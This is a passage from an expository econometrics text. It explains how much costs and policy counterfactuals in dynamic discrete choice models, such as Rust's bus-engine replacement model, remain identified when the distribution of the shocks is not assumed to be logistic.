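Now suppose the owner replaces a low-wear machine with a different probability q below one half, with everything else unchanged. The same steps show that c can be anything up to 2 ln 2 / q. This ceiling is 3.5 units at q = 0.4, 139 units at q = 0.01 and nearly 14,000 units at q = 0.0001. The logit estimates at the last two values are 4.6 and 9.2 units. The ceiling grows in proportion to 1/q, while the logit estimate grows only with the logarithm of 1/q. Assuming a zero median halves the ceiling, but it still grows in proportion to 1/q.

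This comes from the last inequality in the chain, δ_L > −e_L/p_L. If the owner almost never replaces, all we learn about the lower tail of F is how much probability lies beyond the value gap. A probability of one in 10,000 can lie very far out and barely change the mean. In an earlier draft, Norets and Tang conclude that, in general, the identified set can be very large when all the choice probabilities are near 0 or near 1, and should be fairly small when they are near one half. The spacing of the probabilities also matters, because when they are close together, little probability lies between neighbouring δs, which can then be far apart.

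These ceilings also depend on the unit. If we fix the variance of F at π²/3, as Rust did, the ceiling on c in the original example is 2π, or 6.28, rather than 13.86. At q = 0.0001 it is 181 units. Variance counts squared distances, so fixing it limits how far out F can place probability, and the ceiling grows only with the square root of 1/q. Neither figure is more correct than the other. Both describe the same possible behaviour in different units, so a statement such as "the cost may be five times the logit estimate" should specify the unit. Ratios of two costs, such as R/c, avoid the problem.

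### The simulated buses

Norets and Tang first examined what this means for Rust's model without sampling error. They chose the costs, assumed logistic F, solved the model for the exact choice probabilities, and asked which costs an analyst who did not know F could infer from those probabilities.

Norets and Tang kept the 90 mileage bins and set the flow utility of replacing an engine to zero in all of them. The flow utility of keeping an engine in bin k is θ₀ + θ₁k, where θ₀ measures what Zurcher saves by not buying an engine and θ₁, which is negative, measures how much that saving shrinks per bin as operating costs rise. They set θ₀ = 5.0727 and θ₁ = −0.002293. The slope and the mileage transitions are Rust's estimates for the 1975 buses. Norets and Tang roughly halved Rust's replacement cost and lowered his discount factor from 0.9999 to 0.999, because otherwise their simulated records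 contained no replacements at very low mileages.

When F is unknown, the identified set for these two parameters contains values up to five times the true ones. The straight line limits the size of the set because it imposes one slope on all 90 bins, so the analyst cannot use the freedom in F separately at each mileage.

Without the assumption that operating costs are linear in mileage, the identified set is much larger. Finding the whole set would mean searching over 90 separate operating costs, which is impractical, but one can guess a member and verify it. Norets and Tang report that the set contains costs more than three orders of magnitude larger than the true ones. They explain this by the same link, −e/p. If the probability of replacing a new engine is of the order of 0.0001, the value gap at that mileage can reach the order of 10,000 units.

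That explanation fits Rust's own estimates better than the simulated ones. Replacing an engine that has just been replaced does not change the future, so the value gap is minus the flow utility of keeping it. In the simulation the gap is −5.07, which implies a replacement probability of about 0.006 under the logistic distribution. The inequality then allows a gap of up to about 220 units, about 44 times the true gap. With Rust's replacement cost of 10.075, the probability is about 0.00004 and the gap can reach nearly 33,000 units, more than 3,000 times the logit value. In both cases, the data barely limit the cost of running a nearly new engine unless the researcher assumes something about the shape of the cost curve, the shape of F, or both.

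Bands around the logistic quantiles considerably shrink the set for the linear costs. The set for a multiplier of 1 lies inside the unrestricted set, the set for 0.25 is smaller still, and all three contain the true values. Norets and Tang found much smaller effects on predicted behaviour than on these cost parameters.

Norets and Shimizu found the same set by a different method. They modelled F as a mixture of Gumbel distributions with an unknown number of components, and estimated the mixture and the costs together by Bayesian methods. These methods start from a prior distribution, which expresses what the researcher believes before seeing the data, and update it to a posterior. They used the same simulated choice probabilities, treating them as the frequencies in 3 and then 10 observations per mileage bin. Many draws from the prior lay outside the identified set found by the linear programs.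 The posterior draws concentrated on the set as the number of observations rose, and the algorithm moved through the set repeatedly over 500,000 steps. Logit would report a single point among these draws.

### The discount factor

So far the analyst has known β. Norets and Tang also computed the set of straight-line costs for each value of β on a fine grid between 0 and 1. Without bands, none of these sets was empty. The behaviour of a Zurcher with a discount factor of 0.999 is therefore compatible with any degree of impatience, given a suitable F and suitable costs. The compatible costs vary with β, so the joint set of β and costs is still informative, and learning β from another source would narrow down the costs.

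With the narrowest band, the values of β that fit run from 0.52 up to 1. Below 0.52, no linear cost curve reproduces the choices with an F that close to the logistic. Evidence about patience in these data therefore comes partly from the assumed shape of the shocks. Rust's comparison of a β of 0.9999 with a β of 0 assumed a logistic F, and the simulation shows that the same kind of comparison has no power once F is free. Even the narrowest band rules out only strong impatience, since a monthly discount factor of 0.52 means caring about next month roughly half as much as this month, which is implausible for a maintenance manager.

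### Zurcher's actual records

With real records, the choice probabilities are estimates, so sampling error adds to the uncertainty about the shock distribution. For the 1975 buses, Rust's estimates on this scale were θ₀ = 10.075 (standard error 1.582) and θ₁ = −0.002293 (standard error 0.000639). These imply 90% confidence intervals of roughly 7.5 to 12.7 for θ₀ and −0.0033 to −0.0012 for θ₁. Both intervals account for the limited number of buses but are calculated as if the logistic distribution were certain.

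Norets and Tang built a 90% confidence set that allows for both. They first estimated the choice probabilities and the mileage transitions, requiring only that some F and some straight-line cost curve could generate them. For each combination of probabilities in a 90% region around the best estimate, they then computed the identified set of costs, and they combined these sets. The result agreed with the simulations, and they concluded that assumptions about the shock distribution "can have an enormous effect on parameter estimates" in models of this kind.

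Starting from the choice probabilities and joining up the identified sets keeps the result from depending, in large samples, on the prior within the identified set, though Norets and Tang acknowledge that the result may be wider than necessary. That dependence would arise if one put a prior directly on θ₀, θ₁ and F and reported the region that holds 90% of the posterior. The data cannot distinguish between points inside the identified set, so as the records accumulate, the posterior within the set follows the prior. With a prior spread evenly over the set, the 90% region would leave out a tenth of it with no basis in the data. Norets and Shimizu add that it is hard to choose a prior for the shock distribution that implies an even spread over the costs, and their own prior did not.

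## Which predictions about policy changes can be made without the assumption?

Costs five times the true ones may also explain Zurcher's behaviour, but predictions of what he would do under a new policy need not be that uncertain. A researcher who overstates the costs must pair them with a shock distribution F that offsets the error at every mileage on record. The forecast uses the same F, which may offset much of the error again. Norets and Tang therefore treat predicted behaviour as the main object of interest, and the utilities and F mostly as means of predicting it.

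### One shock distribution before and after

The counterfactual choice probability p̃(x) is the probability of replacing an engine at mileage x after the policy change. The identified set for these probabilities contains every list of predictions for which some permitted utilities and a single F can produce both the predictions and the observed probabilities. The policy may change the utilities or the mileage transitions in a known way, but it does not change F or the discount factor β.

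To test one candidate list, Norets and Tang write the linear equation linking utilities to choices twice, once for the observed probabilities and once for the candidate ones. They then merge the two lists, sort the result from largest to smallest and apply the chain of inequalities to it. Because both lists share the same F, a predicted probability of 0.03 must have a value gap between those of observed probabilities 0.02 and 0.04. The average shock within each interval between neighboring value gaps must also lie inside that interval.

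Because the candidate probabilities are fixed numbers, all these conditions are linear in the remaining unknowns, which in the bus model are two cost parameters, 180 truncated means and the median of F. A linear program finds the values that minimize the largest violation. The candidate belongs to the identified set if that minimum is zero.

Some predictions can be ruled out even when the researcher puts no restriction on utilities. One is that a replacement subsidy changes nobody's behaviour. If the choice probabilities stayed the same, the value gaps and truncated means would too, and the equation would imply that replacing every month compares with never replacing exactly as it did before the subsidy. But the subsidy makes replacing every month more attractive, so the prediction is impossible. Norets and Tang prove that the prediction of no change fails for any payoff change that alters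 the comparison between these two extreme policies. On its own, their result excludes only that prediction.

### A subsidy for the two-state machine

We can draw a much stronger conclusion about the machine with two states of wear. Its owner replaces it with probability 0.1 when wear is low and 0.5 when wear is high. Wear adds c to the running cost, and a replacement costs R. Suppose the government pays a subsidy of s = c/2 for every replacement, now and in all later periods.

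The value gap in the high state is always c above the gap in the low state, so the subsidy raises both gaps by the same amount. Call it Δ. From the earlier formula for R, the gap in the low state satisfies

δ(low) = −R + s + 0.9[h(δ(low)) − h(δ(high))],

where h is the option price. The direct effect of the subsidy is s. There is also an offsetting effect, because the subsidy will still be there next period and owners of worn machines will collect it more often. Ending up with a worn machine is therefore less of a threat, and keeping becomes a little more attractive today.

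The size of this offset depends on F, but only within limits. If both gaps rise by a small amount, h(δ(low)) − h(δ(high)) falls by that amount times F(δ(high)) − F(δ(low)). This difference between two probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so each unit of increase in the gaps uses up between 1 and 1.9 units of subsidy. Hence, for every F,

s/(1 + 0.9) < Δ < s.

When s is half of c, the gaps rise by between 0.26c and 0.5c. In the low state the gap started c below the median of F, so it stays below the median, and the replacement probability must rise from 0.1 but remain below 0.5. In the high state the gap started at the median, so the replacement probability must rise above 0.5.

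If F is logistic, both gaps rise by 0.78 units, which is 71 per cent of the subsidy, and the new probabilities are 0.195 in the low state and 0.686 in the high state. Without an assumption about F, the low-state probability under the same policy could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5, and the high-state probability anywhere between 0.5 and 1. These bounds are sharp, and any combination of the two probabilities is possible for some F. Owners respond strongly to the subsidy if F puts a lot of probability just above the old gaps, and hardly at all if it puts none there.

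A government would probably care more about the total number of replacements, since it pays for each one. A machine has low wear only if its owner replaced it in the previous period, so in the long run the share of low-wear machines equals the replacement rate r. That gives r = p(high)/(1 + p(high) − p(low)), which is 0.36 before the subsidy.

| Assumption about F | Low state | High state | Long-run replacement rate |
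|---|---|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| With the subsidy, any F | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| With the subsidy, symmetric F | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| With the subsidy, normal F | 0.205 | 0.677 | 0.46 |
| With the subsidy, logistic F | 0.195 | 0.686 | 0.46 |

The normal and logistic distributions agree almost perfectly here, which could make a researcher who tried only those two overconfident. Symmetry is a much weaker assumption than either, but it still bounds the long-run replacement rate. If F is symmetric, its median is zero, so after the subsidy the low-state gap is more than c/2 below zero and the high-state gap is less than c/2 above it. The two probabilities then add up to less than 1, which keeps the long-run replacement rate below one half.

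Any subsidy smaller than c would, by the same argument, leave the low-wear replacement probability below 0.5, and any subsidy above 1.9c would raise it above 0.5. Between those values, whether it exceeds 0.5 depends on F. Actual subsidies are in dollars, and a researcher who doesn't know F can't express c in dollars unless some other cost is on record. In the earlier example, with a $10,000 replacement cost and a zero median, c was at least $5,500, so any subsidy below $5,500 would leave the low-wear replacement probability below 0.5.

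### Closely spaced observations

The bounds are wide because the data fix F at only two points. Observations between those points would narrow the bounds. Suppose some owners started with second-hand machines that were either a quarter or half worn. These cost c/4 and c/2 to run in the current period and are fully worn in the next, so their value gaps are c/4 and c/2 above the gap for a fresh machine. Suppose also that owners replace 16 per cent of the quarter-worn machines and 25 per cent of the half-worn ones, as the logistic distribution would imply.

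The subsidy raises the gap for a fresh machine by between 0.26c and 0.5c, so the new gap must lie between the old gaps of the quarter-worn and half-worn machines. The new replacement probability must therefore lie between 0.16 and 0.25, whatever F is. The width of the range falls from 0.4 to 0.09. The logit answer, 0.195, is inside this range, but the researcher can now get a close estimate without assuming logit.

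This argument depends on running costs that rise in proportion to wear. Without such a shape restriction, the researcher could not tell how far apart the different machines' value gaps are. The restriction lets the researcher read each observed probability as the value of F at a known point.

The extra observations don't help in the high state, because the subsidy pushes the gap there above every observed gap, where F can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Only data on machines in even worse condition would narrow this range. Similarly, a tax would push the gap for a fresh machine below every observed gap, so the replacement probability could be anywhere between 0 and 0.1. If the lowest observed probability is tiny, the range is narrow in absolute terms, but the researcher still can't tell whether the tax would cut these replacements by 5 per cent or by 95 per cent.

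### The bus experiment

Norets and Tang's experiment with simulated buses shows both effects. They changed the monthly mileage but kept the costs, the discount factor and F the same. The probability that a kept engine stays in its bin rose from 0.392 to 0.6, and the probability that it moves up one bin fell from 0.595 to 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for moving up two bins. The buses then average about 2,500 miles a month instead of 3,100.

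Slower wear could make replacement more or less common, because it raises the value of both a new engine and an old one, and the effect on choices depends on which rises more. With the simulated costs, the value of a new engine rises more at every mileage above the lowest bin, so replacement becomes slightly more likely there. In the lowest bin, the researcher can predict without knowing F that replacement won't change, because an engine there faces the same future whether Zurcher keeps it or replaces it.

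For the other bins, Norets and Tang had to find a set in a space with one dimension per bin, which is too large to search point by point. They started from the logit prediction, which must belong to the set, and took random steps from there, keeping only the steps that passed the linear-programming test. In a supplement, they used a different search method, which generates known members of the set and then explores along the lines that connect them. The two methods gave nearly the same ranges, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the algorithm.

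The identified sets are narrow below bin 85 and much wider from bin 85 to bin 90. This would be expected if the new policy moves the value gaps of the top few bins past the highest observed gap, while those of the other bins fall among closely spaced observations. The linear cost curve plays the same role here as proportional running costs do for the second-hand machines.

The bands around the logistic quantiles had shrunk the set of possible costs, but they hardly affected the predictions for most bins. The same data and model can therefore leave costs very uncertain while nearly determining the response to this policy.

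The bins with wide sets start at 420,000 miles, and the highest mileage at replacement in Rust's records is 387,300. A forecast of how many engines the Madison garage will need next year would therefore hardly depend on those bins, though a forecast for a company that plans to run its buses much longer might.

#### Sampling error

Norets and Tang then asked how much the uncertainty about F adds to ordinary sampling error. They simulated 5,000 buses, each starting with a new engine and running until its first replacement, and estimated the new choice probabilities without assuming a distribution. A run of 3 million random steps takes about 13 days, at 38 seconds per 100 steps.

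Giving each bin's replacement probability an independent uniform prior between 0 and 1 would practically amount to assuming that Zurcher always replaces the oldest engines. The model requires the probabilities to rise with mileage, so the highest-mileage bin would get the largest of 90 independent uniform draws, which averages 0.99. Norets and Tang instead used a more flexible prior that lets the probabilities in different bins move together.

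For most bins, the identified sets were small relative to the spread of the estimates, so an analyst with these data would gain more from additional buses than from learning F. Sampling error would matter even more in the real records, since Rust had only 104 buses.

The estimates were much less precise at high mileages because few simulated engines survived that long. The posterior density for the replacement probability peaked at more than 500 at bin 5 and close to 20 at bin 80. If the densities were bell-shaped, their standard deviations would be less than 0.001 and about 0.02. At bins 80, 85 and 90, the posterior densities under the new policy were almost flat unless Norets and Tang kept F within the narrowest band around the logistic distribution, which made the estimates much more informative. A logit estimate at those mileages would look precise mainly because logit assumes the shape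 of F.

### The kind of policy matters

*Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes* (Tang, 2009), an earlier paper on the same approach, works through several policies in models with three observed states. The researcher is assumed to know only that F has a median of zero and does not vary with the state and, in most of the examples, how some of the utilities rank.

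A lump-sum policy, which adds a known amount to each payoff, is the most favourable case. Subtracting the equations for the old situation from those for the new one removes the unknown utilities. The three remaining equations, one per state, link the new probabilities to the old ones through F alone. In Tang's example, adding a ranking of the utilities made the identified set only slightly smaller.

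If the policy changes the transitions between states, in general only one equation free of the utilities remains. A 10 per cent tax on every payoff is no harder to handle than a lump sum, because it multiplies the utility side of every equation by 0.9 and the utilities still cancel. Percentage changes that differ between states and actions are harder. In Tang's example, some payoffs fall by as much as 20 per cent while others rise by 10 per cent, and no equation free of the utilities remains. The identified set was much larger than in the examples with new transitions.

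Shape restrictions can make up for the lost equations. In the bus model, the old and new situations together give 180 equations, which contain only two unknown utilities if the cost curve is a straight line. Even when F is known, the data may not determine a prediction exactly. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues address this problem in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* by bounding predictions under mild restrictions on payoffs.

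### How far the bus result carries

All these predictions assume that the policy does not change F. This may be reasonable for a small subsidy, but less so for new bus routes. A route with more stops might reduce monthly mileage and also cause more breakdowns, which are part of the shocks. If F can change freely, we may not be able to predict even the direction of the effect. For example, suppose the two-state machine has its logit costs (c = 2.20 and R = 3.65) and the same subsidy, but the shocks almost disappear when the policy starts. Owners would then replace every worn machine and almost no fresh ones, so the low-state probability would fall from 0.1 towards zero despite the subsidy.

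The bus experiment also covers only one case, with a linear cost curve, a halved replacement cost, a moderate change in mileage and data generated by a logistic F. Norets and Tang looked only at choice probabilities, whereas Christensen and Connault also consider a policy's effect on welfare.

In the supplement, Norets and Tang also predict how the firm that decides each period whether to operate in a market would respond to a policy that raises the cost of entry by 30 per cent. They plot the identified set for the 30 states but don't report its widths or compare it with sampling error, so this example neither confirms nor contradicts the bus result.

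Norets and Shimizu found in simulations that the standard logit model could be misleading, especially for counterfactuals, when the true shocks were not extreme-value. When they dropped the extreme-value assumption in a model of workers who choose whether to seek medical care and whether to stay at home, the model's predictions became more uncertain.

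## What changes when there are more than two options?

If the owner of the two-state machine could also repair it, there would be three options, and the choice would depend on two shock differences, one between keeping and repairing and the other between keeping and replacing. The shock distribution F would then be the joint distribution of these two differences. With J + 1 options, F is the joint distribution of J shock differences.

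With more than two options, choice probabilities no longer put the observed states in a single order, because owners may repair more machines in one state and replace more in another. Correlations between the shocks to different options also start to matter. A shortage of mechanics, for example, would make repairing and replacing unattractive in the same month. If repairs become unavailable, most owners who would have repaired will replace instead if such shared shocks are common, but more of them will keep the machine if the two shocks are unrelated. The frequency of each option in one state doesn't reveal which is true.

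### Values and probabilities when F is known

For a known shock distribution, the formulas for two options extend to any number. Chiong, Galichon and Shum (2016), in *Duality in dynamic discrete-choice models*, start from the expected maximum,

G(v) = E[max over d of (v_d + ε_d)],

which is the value V̄ that the decision-maker expects before seeing the shocks, written as a function of the action values. G is convex. For any fixed shocks, the largest of several straight-line functions is convex, and averaging over the shocks preserves this. The slope of G with respect to v_d is the probability of choosing d, by the same penny argument that Rust's result gave for replacing an engine. So the full list of choice probabilities is the gradient of G.

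Recovering values from probabilities means going the other way, which requires the convex conjugate of G:

G*(p) = max over v of { Σ_d p_d v_d − G(v) }.

At the maximum, each p_d equals the slope of G with respect to v_d, so the maximizing v generates the observed probabilities. If the differences between shocks can take any value, this v is unique except for a constant added to every option. G* also gives V̄, the other quantity that a dynamic model needs. Chiong and colleagues show that −G*(p) is the average shock of the chosen option, so V̄ = Σ_d p_d v_d − G*(p).

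With independent Gumbel shocks, G is the log-sum over all the options, and G*(p) is Σ_d p_d ln p_d, the negative entropy of the choice probabilities. The maximizing values are v_d = ln p_d plus a constant, which gives the log-odds formula again.

Most other distributions have no such formula, but Chiong and colleagues compute G* by linear programming. They draw many shock vectors from the assumed distribution, then assign each draw to an option so that each option receives its observed share of the draws and the sum of the shocks for the assigned options is as large as possible. The values are the amounts that, when added to the shocks, make each draw's assigned option its best one. In a simulated model with three options, 30 states and correlated normal shocks, estimates from 5,000 draws were close to the true flow utilities. The method still requires researchers to assume a distribution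 F, though it can help them compare different assumptions.

### Cyclic monotonicity

If F is unknown, G is unknown too, but it is still convex. With two options, this means that a higher value gap goes with a higher probability. The counterpart for many options is cyclic monotonicity, which Shi, Shum and Song (2018), in *Estimating Semi-Parametric Panel Multinomial Choice Models Using Cyclic Monotonicity*, use to estimate preferences without specifying F. For any two states a and b,

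Σ_d [v_d(a) − v_d(b)] × [p_d(a) − p_d(b)] ≥ 0.

In state a, the decision-maker could respond to each draw of the shocks as if the state were b, but this can't beat the best plan for a. Likewise, the best plan for a can't beat the best plan for b in state b. Because both states share the same F, adding the two comparisons cancels the average shocks and leaves Σ_d [v_d(a) − v_d(b)][p_d(a) − p_d(b)] ≥ 0. For a longer cycle of states x₁, x₂, …, x_M that returns to x₁, the condition is Σ_m Σ_d [v_d(x_m) − v_d(x_{m+1})] p_d(x_m) ≥ 0.

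Here are invented probabilities for the machine with a repair option, with the value gaps that logit would infer from them.

| | Keep | Repair | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, low wear | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability, high wear | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Logit value relative to keeping, low wear | 0 | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| Logit value relative to keeping, high wear | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

Let A be the amount by which wear raises the value of repairing relative to keeping, and B the corresponding amount for replacing. The probability of repair rises by 0.1 and that of replacement by 0.3, so the inequality is 0.1A + 0.3B ≥ 0, or A + 3B ≥ 0. The logit values, A = 1.25 and B = 2.23, satisfy it easily, but A = −3 and B = 1 also satisfy it, with equality.

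No shock distribution could produce that last pair. Repairing would lose 3 units relative to keeping and 4 relative to replacing, so it would be the best option for fewer draws of the shocks, yet owners repair more often. If A were zero or negative, repair could become more common only if its utility rose relative to replacing. Replacing would then have lost utility relative to both other options, and its probability could not have risen from 0.1 to 0.4. So A must be positive, and by the same argument so must B, whatever F is. Cyclic monotonicity is therefore necessary for the shock model but not sufficient.

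Cyclic monotonicity also holds in models without random shocks. In a perturbed utility model, a person picks the choice probabilities p to maximize Σ_d p_d v_d − C(p), where C is convex. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) uses this class because it covers both additive random shocks and a preference for randomizing. Choices that satisfy cyclic monotonicity therefore don't show that shocks cause people's choices to vary.

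#### What the inequalities can deliver

Shi and colleagues apply the two-state inequality to people observed in two periods. Comparing the periods cancels each person's lasting taste for each option. The resulting inequalities are linear in the weights that people put on the options' characteristics, and with enough variation in those characteristics they determine the weights up to scale. The shocks may be correlated across options in any way, whereas some earlier estimators required them to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the options' shocks leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Pakes and Porter (2021), in *Moment Inequalities for Multinomial Choice with Fixed Effects*, derive different inequalities that give the sharp identified set for this kind of model. However, the method of Shi and colleagues excludes characteristics that depend on past choices, such as mileage since the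 last engine replacement.

The inequalities can also bound predictions, such as products' market shares after a price change. A method by Chiong, Hsieh and Shum computes these bounds from the shares and average utilities in many observed markets. It originally used only cycles of two markets, because 22 markets already have about 10²⁰ possible cycles. *Efficient counterfactual estimation in semiparametric discrete choice models* (Franguridi, 2021) shows that a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths through a network covers all the cycles in seconds.

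In simulations with three products and logit shocks, the bounds on the first product's share after a 1 per cent rise in its price were 4.5 percentage points wide with 200 markets and 0.7 points wide with 500. The bounds on the other two shares were about 3.5 points wide with 500 markets and no narrower with 1,000. These widths are large for such a small price change, since a product with a 30 per cent share and a price elasticity of −3 would lose only about 0.9 points. Longer cycles narrowed the bounds by about 5 per cent on average, which Franguridi considers unlikely to matter in practice.

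### The red bus and the blue bus

Independent Gumbel shocks impose much more than cyclic monotonicity. They imply Luce's rule, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this rule, the odds between any two options don't depend on which other options are available, so a third option takes customers from the first two in proportion to their shares.

*Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a standard example, in which a traveller takes a car half the time and a blue bus half the time. A bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The new bus should mainly split the existing bus trips, leaving the car at one half and each bus at one quarter. Logit instead gives each option one third, so the car loses a third of its trips.

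The error comes from assuming that the shocks are independent. A late meeting or a rainy morning should affect both buses alike, but logit draws a separate shock for each, which gives buses two chances at a high one. This assumption also distorts estimation. If the true shares are one half for the car and one quarter for each bus, the logit estimate of each bus's utility is 0.69 units below the car's, although all three are equally good.

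In a dynamic model, the extra draw also raises the continuation value. Duplicating an option with choice probability p adds ln(1 + p) to the log-sum in a single period, or 0.41 units for the red bus. If the duplicate stays available, the decision-maker expects this kind of gain in every later period.

Take the original two-state machine without repairs, at its logit costs. Suppose a second supplier starts to offer the same replacement at the same price. The log-sum becomes

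ln(e^(v₀) + 2e^(v₁)) = ln(e^(v₀) + e^(v₁ + ln 2)),

so logit treats the second supplier exactly like a permanent subsidy of ln 2, or 0.69 units, on every replacement. Solving the model again raises the total replacement probability from 0.10 to 0.15 in the low state and from 0.50 to 0.62 in the high state. The long-run replacement rate goes from 0.36 to 0.42. The expected value of owning a worn machine rises by 2.8 units, more than three-quarters of the cost of a replacement. If the suppliers are truly interchangeable, all these changes should be zero.

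In the high state, the odds between keeping the machine and using the first supplier also change, from 1:1 to about 1:0.82. Independence of irrelevant alternatives holds when values are fixed, but here the new option changes the continuation values. So a dynamic logit model need not show the proportional substitution of a static one, though the owner still gains from having a meaningless choice.

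Logit can still predict well when the options are distinct. Scheid and colleagues recall that McFadden's logit model predicted very accurately how travellers would switch to BART, the rail system of the San Francisco Bay Area. They also describe the usual fix for logit's errors, mixed logit, which averages logit models over people or moods with different preferences. Such mixtures can approximate any random utility model, so an unrestricted mixture avoids logit's errors but loses most of its predictive power. For example, if we know only that the car and the blue bus each have half the trips, the car's share after a new option is added could be anywhere from 0 to one half. Scheid and colleagues show how to compute sharp bounds of this kind from choices observed in several sets of options, and they prove that mixtures with few preference types can produce every value between the bounds.

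### Identified sets in dynamic models

Cyclic monotonicity eliminates the average shocks, but a dynamic model needs them to calculate continuation values. *Semiparametric Identification of Dynamic Multinomial Choice Models* (Norets, 2011) gives the exact condition that takes their place, which extends the chain of inequalities for two options to more than two.

Each observed state divides the space of shock differences into convex regions, one for each option that could be best. Overlaying these divisions for all states cuts the space into smaller cells. A suitable F exists if and only if one can give every cell a positive probability and an average shock that lies inside the cell. The cell probabilities must add up to the choice probabilities, and the cell averages must reproduce the truncated means and an overall mean of zero. The rest of the model is unchanged. As before, Norets handles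 counterfactuals by overlaying the cells for the old and new situations.

With three options, the data no longer determine the probabilities of the cells, as they do with two options, where the cells are intervals. In the example with repairs, suppose wear raises the value of replacing more than the value of repairing. Some draws of the shocks that lead to a repair in the low state may then lead to a replacement in the high state. These draws could have any probability from 0 to 0.2, because the probabilities of other draws can adjust to fit the same data.

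The computation is much harder with more than two options. The conditions that keep each average inside its cell now contain products of an unknown probability and an unknown value gap, so they are no longer linear. Norets points out that checking such a system is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. He suggests drawing the value gaps at random, which makes the remaining conditions linear, and exploring the identified set one draw at a time. He computed no example and left applications to future work.

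Norets and Shimizu later judged this approach computationally infeasible for many options and used their mixtures of Gumbel distributions instead. The shocks are independent within each component, but mixing components with different averages can make the shocks correlated. Their model of medical care and absence from work, which follows earlier work by Gilleskie, has four options. They simulated 100 people over eight periods with shocks from a mixture of two Gumbel components, and then predicted how many doctor visits people would make if visits were free.

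The true expected number of visits was 1.49 before the change and 2.31 after it. Logit did well on existing behaviour, estimating 1.35 visits with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.55. For free visits it estimated 1.70, and its interval, from 1.46 to 1.94, did not contain the true value. The mixture model's point estimate was hardly better, at 1.72, but its interval for the identified set ran from 1.10 to 3.99, which is six times as wide as the logit interval and contains the true value. Part of that width is due to sampling error, since the data covered only 100 people.

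## How much do results move if the shocks are only slightly different from extreme-value?

Dropping the extreme-value assumption altogether gives wide ranges, partly because the ranges allow for shock distributions that nobody would propose for a real garage, such as two narrow clusters with almost nothing between them. A researcher who thinks logit is roughly right may only want to know how far an answer could move if the true distribution were close to Gumbel. Norets and Tang's bands around the logistic quantiles limit the departure at each value gap separately. Christensen and Connault (*Econometrica*, 2023) limit it for the distribution as a whole. Their method works with any number of options and bounds welfare effects as well as choice probabilities.

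### A ball around the Gumbel distribution

The method uses the joint distribution of all the shocks, not just F, the distribution of their difference. The benchmark is independent Gumbel shocks. Any other joint distribution with a density is a reweighting of this benchmark. Let m(ε) be the new density at ε divided by the Gumbel density there, so that a weight of 2 makes shocks near ε twice as common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, is then

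D = E*[m ln m],

where E* averages over the Gumbel benchmark. D is zero if every weight is 1 and positive otherwise. The ball of radius r contains all distributions with D no greater than r. Christensen and Connault use a variant that is identical for weights up to e (about 2.72) and penalises larger weights more heavily. The plain version would break down here, because Gumbel shocks have too long an upper tail.

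The radius r is the largest allowed value of D. For draws from the new distribution, D is the average log-likelihood advantage per draw of that distribution over the benchmark. If a researcher could see the shocks, about 300 draws from a distribution with D = r = 0.01 would give an average total advantage of 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the new distribution. Changing the unit of utility from dollars to thousands of dollars does not change r.

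The normal distribution's divergence from the logistic distribution with the same variance is 0.0105, so a radius of 0.01 is about the distance between logit and probit, the corresponding model with normal shocks. Many economists would call that a slight change.

But the ball also contains distributions that differ from the logistic mainly in the far tail. Suppose Zurcher replaces one engine in a thousand at some mileage, which under logit implies a value gap of −6.9. If we raise the logistic's total probability below −10.9 from about 0.00002 to 0.001 and scale the rest down slightly, a value gap of −10.9 also leads him to replace one engine in a thousand. Apart from small adjustments to restore the mean and variance, the divergence is 0.01. The two distribution functions never differ by more than 0.001, so they look the same on a graph, yet the inferred gap is 4 units larger.

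### Searching the ball

The search for the highest and lowest counterfactual has an inner and an outer part. The inner part holds the costs and value functions fixed, so each of the model's requirements becomes a condition on an average over the shocks. At each mileage, the shocks that make replacement the best option must have total probability p(x). The value function must equal the average value of the better option, as the Bellman equation requires, both before and after the policy change. The shocks must also have mean zero and the Gumbel variance.

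Each of these conditions has the form E*[m g_j] = P_j, where g_j is a known function of the shocks and P_j is a known number. The counterfactual is E*[m t]. If it is a choice probability, t(ε) is 1 when the shocks lead to replacement under the new policy and 0 otherwise. All these expressions are linear in m, and the ball is convex, so any local optimum of the inner search is also a global one. However, m is a function, so the inner search is over infinitely many values.

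Convex duality replaces this function with a short list of numbers. Attach a price λ_j to each condition and a price μ to divergence. At given prices, one can choose the best weight for each ε separately, and with the Kullback–Leibler measure it is proportional to

exp((t(ε) − Σ_j λ_j g_j(ε)) / μ).

Putting these weights back into the problem shows that the highest counterfactual is the minimum, over μ > 0 and all the λ_j, of

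μ ln E*[exp((t − Σ_j λ_j g_j)/μ)] + μr + Σ_j λ_j P_j.

There is one more unknown than there are conditions, however large the ball is. The average is taken over the benchmark distribution, so the computer can draw Gumbel shocks once and reuse them. The solution also gives μ, the rate at which the bound rises with the radius. One finds the lowest counterfactual by maximizing −t and changing the sign of the result.

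The outer problem repeats this calculation for different costs and value functions. It isn't convex, so Christensen and Connault start from many different points in the hope of finding the true extremes. They also speed up the calculation by moving the Bellman equations out of the inner problem. For the bus model of Norets and Tang, this cuts the inner problem from 272 conditions to 92 and, at r = 1, the time to solve it once from 44 seconds to about a quarter of a second.

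Welfare gains are simpler because they depend on the shocks only through the costs and the value functions. For each candidate set of costs and value functions, the inner problem finds the smallest divergence at which some distribution satisfies the conditions. Candidates for which that divergence is at most r remain, and the bounds are the lowest and highest gains among them.

The weights at the solution describe the least favourable distribution, the one in the ball that gives the counterfactual its lowest or highest value. Researchers can plot it and judge whether it is believable.

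#### Very small and very large balls

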